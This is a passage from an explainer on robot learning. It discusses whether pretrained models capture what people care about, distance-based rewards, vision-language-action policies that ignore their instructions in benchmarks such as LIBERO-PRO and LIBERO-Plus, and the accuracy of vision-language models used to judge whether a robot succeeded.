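Treating the language model's estimates as a starting point also helps. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a language model estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. The robot then gives each feature's weight a prior centred on zero, with a tighter prior for features that are more likely to be irrelevant, and asks the person to compare trajectories that differ in the features the demonstrations neglected. In simulation, this beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only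 a few. The simulated people never cared about any of the objects the researchers had designated as distractors, so the test didn't show how well the method works for someone who does.

Such a person could in principle correct the robot, because the prior makes a nonzero weight on the lamp unlikely without ruling it out. But the robot has little reason to ask about a weight it is already nearly certain of. When it also tells the person which features to focus on, it assumes they ignored all the others, so their answers don't affect the lamp's weight. To learn whether the lamp matters, the robot would sometimes have to ask about a feature the language model had labeled irrelevant.

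## Do large pretrained models already represent what people care about?

A robot with four hand-written features can easily lack the one a person cares about, but a network trained on millions of images and robot recordings probably has features for ordinary things like laptops and people's bodies. Its training data also includes laptops with and without lamps beside them, so a correlation between the two in one kitchen shouldn't hold across the whole dataset. If the network already separates the things people usually care about, a sentence or a few demonstrations should be enough to identify which ones matter to a new user. If all of this is right, nobody needs to deliberately align a robot's representation with a person's, because a large enough model with varied enough training data will already have a suitable one.

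There is a precedent for this in recognising objects in photographs. Engineers once designed the features by hand, but networks trained on large datasets have since learned much better ones.

### Distance to a goal image

Roboticists first adopted large-scale training for encoders, networks that turn a camera image into an embedding. R3M and VIP, both from 2022, were trained on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people's everyday activities. LIV, from 2023, was trained on videos of people cooking, paired with short descriptions.

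VIP and LIV also provide a reward. The robot gets an image g of the finished task and measures how far its current image o is from it:

d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

Training on videos arranges the embeddings so that d(o), the distance from an observation o to the goal image, tends to shrink as a video nears its end. The reward for a step from o to o′ is the decrease in this distance, d(o) − d(o′). LIV can also measure closeness to a sentence.

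Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel when the robot adds up these rewards, leaving d(first image) − d(last image). Every route between the same two images therefore earns the same total. This amounts to potential shaping added to a reward of zero. These rewards can express where the cup should end up, but carrying it over the laptop earns as much as carrying it around the laptop, unless a spill shows in the last image.

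Some methods use −d(o), the negative of the encoder's distance to the goal, as the reward at every step, which favours fast routes. If the distances along the direct route are 2, 1 and 0, the total reward is −3. A detour twice as long, with distances of 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, gets −7.5. The robot would take the detour only if the encoder placed images of a cup near the laptop much further from the goal. Training an encoder on the order of video frames won't produce that effect for a preference only some people have.

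Tian and colleagues tested this kind of reward on a simulated robot that pushes an object to a goal region. The user wanted the robot and the object to stay out of a marked zone. The researchers had fine-tuned the encoder on 500 demonstrations of the task, but the reward was still high for videos in which the robot made progress by going through the zone.

They also compared several encoders on pushing two objects together. The reward was closeness to videos the user liked. With R3M's embeddings, the rank correlation between this reward and the true one was 0.03 for a Franka arm, −0.14 for a Kuka arm and −0.17 on a cluttered table. With embeddings fine-tuned on the user's rankings, the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.61 in all three cases.

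That fine-tuning retrained only the last layer, which computes weighted sums of the outputs of the layer below, so the earlier layers must already have contained much of what the user cared about. The pretrained distances gave it too little weight. This is fairly direct evidence about the representation, although the user was simulated and the researchers measured the resulting rewards and behaviour, not the features themselves.

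### A goal inside a policy

A vision-language-action model usually has no separate reward function. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) write the model's policy as π(a | o, l), the probability of the next short sequence of actions a, given the camera images o and an instruction l. The policy is trained by behavioural cloning, starting from a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect images with text.

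The goal is therefore implicit. The instruction indicates which demonstrations the robot should imitate, and those demonstrations supply whatever the instruction leaves out, such as how far to keep a cup from a laptop. If 70% of the demonstrators who heard "bring me the coffee" took route A and 30% took route B, a robot that imitates them perfectly would take route A 70% of the time, regardless of who is asking.

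The instruction can also be redundant. If each training scene has only one instruction, the images already determine the task, and P(a | o, l) equals P(a | o) throughout the training data. So a network that ignores the instruction fits the data just as well as one that uses it.

### Learning from human video

The best evidence for scale comes from Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence. They fine-tuned the company's π0.5 model on equal parts robot recordings and videos from cameras worn by people, with three to five hours of human video per task. Software tracked the people's hands in three dimensions, so the human data could be used in training as if it came from another kind of robot. In each task, the people demonstrated something missing from the robot recordings.

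| Task | What only the people demonstrated | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The researchers repeated the experiment from six starting points, ranging from a model with no robot training to one trained on the full mixture of tasks, places and robots. Human video didn't help at the two lowest levels of this range, and it helped most with the full mixture. The more varied mixtures presumably contained more recordings too, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

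The eggs are the most informative case because only the human videos showed the goal of sorting them by colour. More varied pretraining made it easier for the robot to learn this goal from people, but without the human videos, it still put eggs into the two cartons more or less at random.

Kareer and colleagues also plotted the model's embeddings with t-SNE, which places similar embeddings close together in two dimensions. Without robot pretraining, the embeddings of human and robot data formed separate clusters. They overlapped more as pretraining became more varied, even though nobody had explicitly trained the model to bring them together. As in *HARP-VLA*, this alignment is between recordings of people and recordings of robots. The plots don't show whether the embeddings represent what the people cared about.

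### Why policies ignore instructions

Adding data helps less if the data is poorly arranged. Open X-Embodiment is a public collection of over a million robot recordings that many laboratories made separately. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

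The researchers analysed 27 of the collection's datasets and found that each contained little variety and overlapped very little with the others. A camera's viewpoint can then reveal which laboratory made a recording, and with it the likely task. They measure this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 if it determines the task and vice versa. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, it equals

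4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and of the viewpoints within each dataset. If each laboratory records one task from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each records four tasks from four viewpoints, in every combination and equally often, C is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33. The viewpoint still rules out half the tasks, though, because it reveals the laboratory. Only overlap removes that clue. If both laboratories use all the viewpoints equally often, the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task.

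Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on a real arm. One set of recordings showed one object from the first viewpoint, and another set showed a different object from the second. When the researchers swapped the pairings, the robot often followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction and succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and eliminated the robot's reliance on viewpoint. Using software to generate images from the other viewpoint raised success to 55%.

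More variety can also do harm. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints in simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on new combinations fell to zero. This is the same problem as with the lamp that always stands next to the laptop.

These experiments measured the policies' behaviour. Xing and colleagues also analysed embeddings, but they used standard vision and language networks to compare the datasets and didn't examine the policies' representations. A policy that follows the viewpoint may still represent both objects well.

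### Changing the goal but not the scene

Developers often report how well a policy does on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in where the objects start. They altered the tasks and tested three models that score over 90% on the original version. Success rates dropped steeply for all three when objects moved or the task changed. The newest model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one set of tasks with moved objects, where the other two scored zero.

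Some of the failures show what the policies had learned. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the place where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when they changed the instruction to "xxx".

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows the success rates of two of the models.

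| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera moved | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot starts in a different pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 61.0% |

Across the ten models, rewording the instruction reduced performance less than almost any other change. To test whether the models had understood the new wording, Fei and colleagues gave them a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well as before on the tasks that involve picking out an object. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object.

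*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests when the instruction matters by replacing every instruction with a generic one such as "do something". A version of π0 still succeeded on 96.2% of the tasks in which each scene has its own target object, but on only 5.4% of the tasks that share one scene and differ in their goal. The robot had seen only one task in each scene of the first group, so it could reasonably guess the goal. A high score on those tasks therefore doesn't show whether the robot can follow an instruction.

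Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, 2.1 points more than π0.5, with 96.2% for changed starting poses and 91.2% for reworded instructions. Moved cameras and large rearrangements remain difficult. ΔWAM doesn't need the large-scale robot pretraining that several of its competitors had, so scale doesn't explain all of this progress. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on the original tasks and 80.03% on 10,030 altered ones, without extra training.

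But rewording an instruction doesn't change the goal, so a policy that ignores instructions can do perfectly on any test that measures how far its score falls below normal when the wording changes. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), one of the newest successors, also compares each policy with its own score under normal conditions. To find out whether a policy follows the stated goal, researchers have to change the goal and keep the scene the same.

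Two 2026 papers changed the instructions given to robot policies, and in both the policies often disregarded the change. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) assigns policies other feasible tasks in LIBERO scenes and finds that they often default to the behaviour they learned for the scene. Its remedy is to have the policy predict an action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerate the difference. If the gripper would move 1 cm left without the instruction and 2 cm left with it, the robot might move it 3 cm. This improved results by up to 15.5%. In *DeRail* (2026), policies often carried on with recognisable manipulation after researchers replaced the instruction, and one grasped an object that belonged to a different task. When the researchers interfered with the images instead, the movements became erratic.

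All of these benchmarks measure behaviour. They show that policies often fail to use the instruction, but they don't show whether its meaning is missing from the representation or present but unused.

### Pretrained models as judges

A large pretrained model can also supply the reward. A vision-language model takes the instruction and a video of the robot's attempt, and scores the robot's success. One advantage over cloning is that developers can easily produce examples in which the instruction matters. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) pairs videos of successful attempts with instructions that the robot did not carry out. The same video then needs a high score with one instruction and a low score with another, so a model can't learn to score it from the images alone.

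Lee and colleagues compared how accurately 22 models scored 2,831 recordings on a scale from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Their own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. They then trained a real robot arm with different rewards and tested each policy 20 times per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
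|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B did less well on other researchers' recordings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

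The judges did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. When it depended on whether two parts had made contact, as in assembly tasks, no model scored above 0.60. If the evidence was unclear, the models tended to label the attempt a success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points.

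*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested how well newer models judge whether a robot has succeeded. On 268 attempts by a low-cost arm called the SO-101, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all reached a balanced accuracy of 92–93%. On 459 attempts from a wider range of laboratories and robots, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 79.1%, GPT-6 Astra 77.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 73.9%. The models saw only four frames of each video, which probably held them back. Some videos are also hard for people to judge; in 65 of 200 clips shared by the public, a human annotator couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded.

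A judge with an accuracy of about 80% can be a serious problem for a robot that fails often. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 70% of failures. It approves 9 successes and 27 failures, so three quarters of the rewarded attempts are failures.

These studies compare the judges' verdicts with labels from people or simulators and don't examine the models' embeddings. The verdicts also concern whether the robot completed the instruction. Chen defines success by the state of the task at the end of the attempt, so a robot that carried coffee over a laptop and set it down safely would count as successful. Chen also warns that a few frames can miss a brief spill.

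### Ordinary goals and individual preferences

For ordinary goals, such as putting a cup on a table, large-scale pretraining has replaced most explicit work on representations. Developers of vision-language-action models don't write a feature for what a cup is or ask people which cups look alike. Much of the remaining work is choosing examples. People still have to record scenes in which the instruction changes what the robot should do, and test the judge models on the robots and tasks they will be used for.

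Individual preferences are harder because the model's input may not contain them. Suppose two people sit at the same table and both say "bring me the coffee", but one wants to protect a laptop and the other is in a hurry. The policy receives the same images and instruction, so it assigns the same probabilities to its actions. In the earlier example, it takes route A 70% of the time for both. A larger model can estimate that 70% more accurately, but it can't distinguish the two people from the same input.

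The robot therefore needs some information from each person, such as a longer instruction, a demonstration or a few rankings, but pretraining reduces how much. A few hours of human video were enough to teach egg sorting, and Tian and colleagues' robots improved considerably after a few dozen rankings. If the person can put the preference into words, "keep it away from my laptop" may be enough, provided the policy follows the instruction rather than just doing what it learned in similar scenes.
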